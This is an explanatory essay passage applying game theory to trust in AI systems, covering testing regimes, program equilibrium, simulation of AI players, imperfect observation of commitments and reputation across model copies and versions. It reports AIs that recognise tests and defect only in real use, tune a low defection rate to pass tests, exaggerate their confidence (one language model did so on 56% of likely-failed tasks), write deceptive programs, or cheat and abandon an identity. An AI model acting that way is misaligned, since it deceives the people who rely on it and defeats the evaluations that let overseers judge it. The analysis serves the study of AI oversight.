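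*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a case where the record consists of tests. A company runs an AI on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no defection, uses another copy 10,000 times. With 50% probability, the AI gains 1 from each defection in real use and nothing from anything else. Otherwise, it always complies. The table adds what the company should believe after a clean record.

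| The defecting type | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an AI with a clean record is this type | Its expected defections in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | Below 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests and chooses its defection rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |

In the last row, the AI chooses the defection rate *d* that maximises *d*(1 − *d*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1/1,001. If the company ran ten times as many tests, the AI would defect about a tenth as often and still have a 37% chance of passing. The AI would behave better, but the company would learn no more about the AI's type. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, likewise find that tests an AI can't distinguish from real tasks can both screen out a misaligned AI and restrain one that gets through.

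Perfect imitation also depends on lapses being visible. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) extends the reputation models to an AI agent that privately knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task. The agent reports high or low confidence, and a user then either pays it to do the task or does the work herself. Some agents are always honest, while strategic ones care only about their fees.

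Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium. If the user expected strategic agents to be honest too, they would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a single acquiescence reveals that the monopolist is weak.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss remains even if the user understands how the agent reports, because the reports lack the information she needs.

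### Players that can read each other's code

If a record can't reveal B's type, A might look at B's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

Suppose both players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 1. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though no later round gives the players a reason to cooperate, so the usual argument that players will defect in the last round fails.

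The program only has to check whether two files match, not understand what the other program would do. This matters for AI models whose code and weights are available but hard to interpret. But both sides must delegate to programs, and neither may change its program after the other has read it.

Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each gets at least the lowest payoff the other can hold them to. In the six-move centipede, that minimum is 30 for A and 10 for B. Programs could therefore support ending the game at any step except step 2, where A gets only 20. To end it at step 6 with (60, 180), for example, A's program passes throughout if the two programs match and takes at step 1 if they don't. B's program takes at step 6 if they match and at step 2 if they don't.

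Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. It is still an equilibrium for both players to use programs that always take, and A would rather end the game at step 5, while B prefers step 6.

Requiring an exact match is also fragile, because two programs that differ by one space would defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the opponent would do against it. Two such programs may simulate each other through many levels, but eventually one simulation cooperates without simulating further, and every level above copies it. The result resembles tit-for-tat in a game with only one round.

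Another approach is to write a program that cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of such a program do cooperate if they may search for long enough proofs, even though the reasoning looks circular. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into a form that a computer can check.

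They also consider programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the opponent belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when higher-scoring programs spread. With no information, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both defect.

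Letting others read a program doesn't guarantee that it is honest. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that others could read, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

### Paying to run a copy first

A person can't easily submit a program, but may be able to run a copy of the AI and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can do this by giving up some payoff. In these games, the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't react to being in one.

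In their example, Alice can trust an AI with $100,000. If it cooperates, she and its maker each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the maker gains $150,000. Without simulation, she refuses. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. In equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would stop paying to check, and the maker would then let it defect. On average, she gains $16,250 and the maker gains $25,000.

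Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides. The six-move centipede game meets this condition. If B had to reveal its plan, it would choose to take at step 6, A would respond by taking at step 5, and both would do better than (30, 10).

Now suppose A can pay 5 to learn B's plan. In one equilibrium, B plans to take at step 6 with probability 90% and at step 4 with probability 10%. A checks with probability 7/9 and takes at step 3 if the check reveals that B plans to take at step 4. Otherwise, A waits until step 5 to take. A averages 139 and B averages 50. The old equilibrium, in which A doesn't check and both players plan to take immediately, remains.

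These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact move. Language models often choose their answers partly at random, so running a copy may reveal only the probability of each move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove the benefit of simulation. With the payoffs in Alice's example, an AI that cooperates just over 80% of the time is still worth trusting once she has checked, so its maker has no reason to make it cooperate more often. But at 80% Alice only breaks even before paying for the check, so she doesn't check and goes back to refusing.

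They prove that this kind of simulation never helps both players in games where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting. It can help both if Alice can trust the AI only partially without its knowing. In one example, full trust earns her 20 if the AI cooperates and loses her 100 if it doesn't, while partial trust earns her 10 or loses her 25. To persuade her to trust it fully, the AI must cooperate at least 88% of the time, which leaves her a profit.

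Simulation can also hurt both players, except in zero-sum games, where it can only help the one who simulates. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two business partners, one of whom protects the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the partnership would never start.

The copy A tests may also differ from the AI that A ends up playing. The other side could supply false code or change the program after the inspection, so what A learns may be wrong.

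### Is a commitment worth anything if others see it imperfectly?

In 1995, the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that a commitment may lose all its value if there is even a small chance that others observe it incorrectly.

In the earlier example, an AI service's customers choose between a customised and a standard product. If a customer buys the customised product, the service earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. If the customer buys the standard one, it earns 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort. Suppose the operator fixes the effort level first, and each customer sees a report of it that is right 99% of the time.

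If customers were certain that the operator had chosen high effort, they would dismiss any report of low effort as an error and buy the customised product anyway. The operator could then switch to low effort and earn 3, so there is no equilibrium in which the operator always chooses high effort. If customers were certain of low effort, they would also ignore the report, and the service would earn 1.

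Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, apply this argument to the chain store. A monopolist has a small chance of being able to commit to a plan for every town, and entrants see the plan with a small error. Suppose the plan calls for fighting in some towns. In the last of these, a monopolist without a commitment acquiesces, because entrants will come into every later town anyway. It has acted like a committed monopolist in every earlier town, so the entrant has learned nothing from those towns and still thinks commitment unlikely. The entrant comes in, so the committed monopolist would have done better not to plan a fight there. The plan therefore cannot have a last fight, which means it cannot include any. Every entrant comes in and the monopolist always acquiesces, as in ordinary backward induction.

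Pooling supports the monopolist's reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model, where the strong monopolist likes to fight. It destroys that reputation here because the strong monopolist has to choose its commitment.

One reply is that commitments can be random. Bagwell himself found that this adds equilibria, and Adolph and Wolfstetter, who excluded random commitments, accept that it could matter in their model too. The service example has three equilibria:

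| Chance of high effort | After a report of high effort, customers buy customised | After a report of low effort, customers buy customised | Service earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Never | 1 |
| 1% | 51% of the time | Never | 1.01 |
| 99% | Always | 49% of the time | 1.99 |

In the last row, occasional low effort gives customers a reason to take reports seriously, and the service earns almost the full 2. Sjaak Hurkens and Eric van Damme proposed a method for selecting equilibria that favours this kind of outcome. Adolph and Wolfstetter call the method unusual because it rejects an equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by switching and keeps one in which that isn't true.

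Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, offer a different reply. Suppose a firm and an AI earn something only if they choose the same one of two contracts. The first pays the firm 4 and the AI 2, and the second pays the firm 2 and the AI 4. The firm chooses first, and both know that the AI won't see its choice. But if the AI thinks the firm believes the AI will see the choice, the AI expects the firm to choose the first contract and does the same. A similar doubt at a much higher order of belief has the same effect, so the firm can have a first mover's advantage even though nobody sees its move. This doesn't help the service, though, because its only equilibrium without observation is low effort.

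Bagwell's argument is weaker if nobody chose the AI's disposition in order to influence A. Suppose training happened to make 10% of such services always choose high effort and the rest always choose low effort. If reports about a service are right 99% of the time, a report of high effort raises a customer's estimate of the chance that the service will choose high effort from 10% to about 92%. The customer wasn't certain beforehand what the service would do, so they have no reason to dismiss the report as an error.

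### Copies and new versions

How one copy of an AI plays can be evidence of how all the others will play. Suppose 10% of models always pass in the centipede game and the rest are self-interested. If A sees a copy pass at step 4, which a self-interested B would never do, A can expect other copies with the same instructions to pass too.

How much A learns from early good behaviour depends on whether the copies care about one another's results. Copies that pursue only their own payoffs have no reason to protect a shared reputation. In the chain store game, this would be like having a different owner in each town. A weak owner would acquiesce, so a single fight would show that the model behind all the copies is strong. But if every copy works to maximise the operator's total profit, they are in the same position as a single monopolist with stores in many towns. A may then learn as little from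 the clean records of a thousand copies as from one long record.

An old version's record is weaker evidence about a new version, as the change in play between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 shows. Suppose A is certain that the old version always passed, and that the update preserved this disposition with probability *k*. If it didn't, A goes back to the 10% prior. A's belief that the new version always passes is then *k* + 0.1(1 − *k*). With *k* at one half, this is 55%, enough for A to pass at both step 1 and step 3. If *k* is below about 39%, A needs further evidence from the new version's own moves to justify passing at step 3.

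The name on a record doesn't reliably identify the model behind it, because an operator can replace the model and keep the name, or keep the model and start a new record under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies AI agents that can abandon an identity after cheating. Suppose an agent with a good record earns 5 a month and would need six months without income to rebuild that record. Ignoring discounting, cheating costs it 30 plus the price of a new identity, so it gains by cheating once it can steal more than that.

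A better record doesn't necessarily prevent cheating, because it attracts more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal. Gatta and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. This makes cheating less attractive even when the agent can easily get a new identity, but it also raises the cost of operating honestly.
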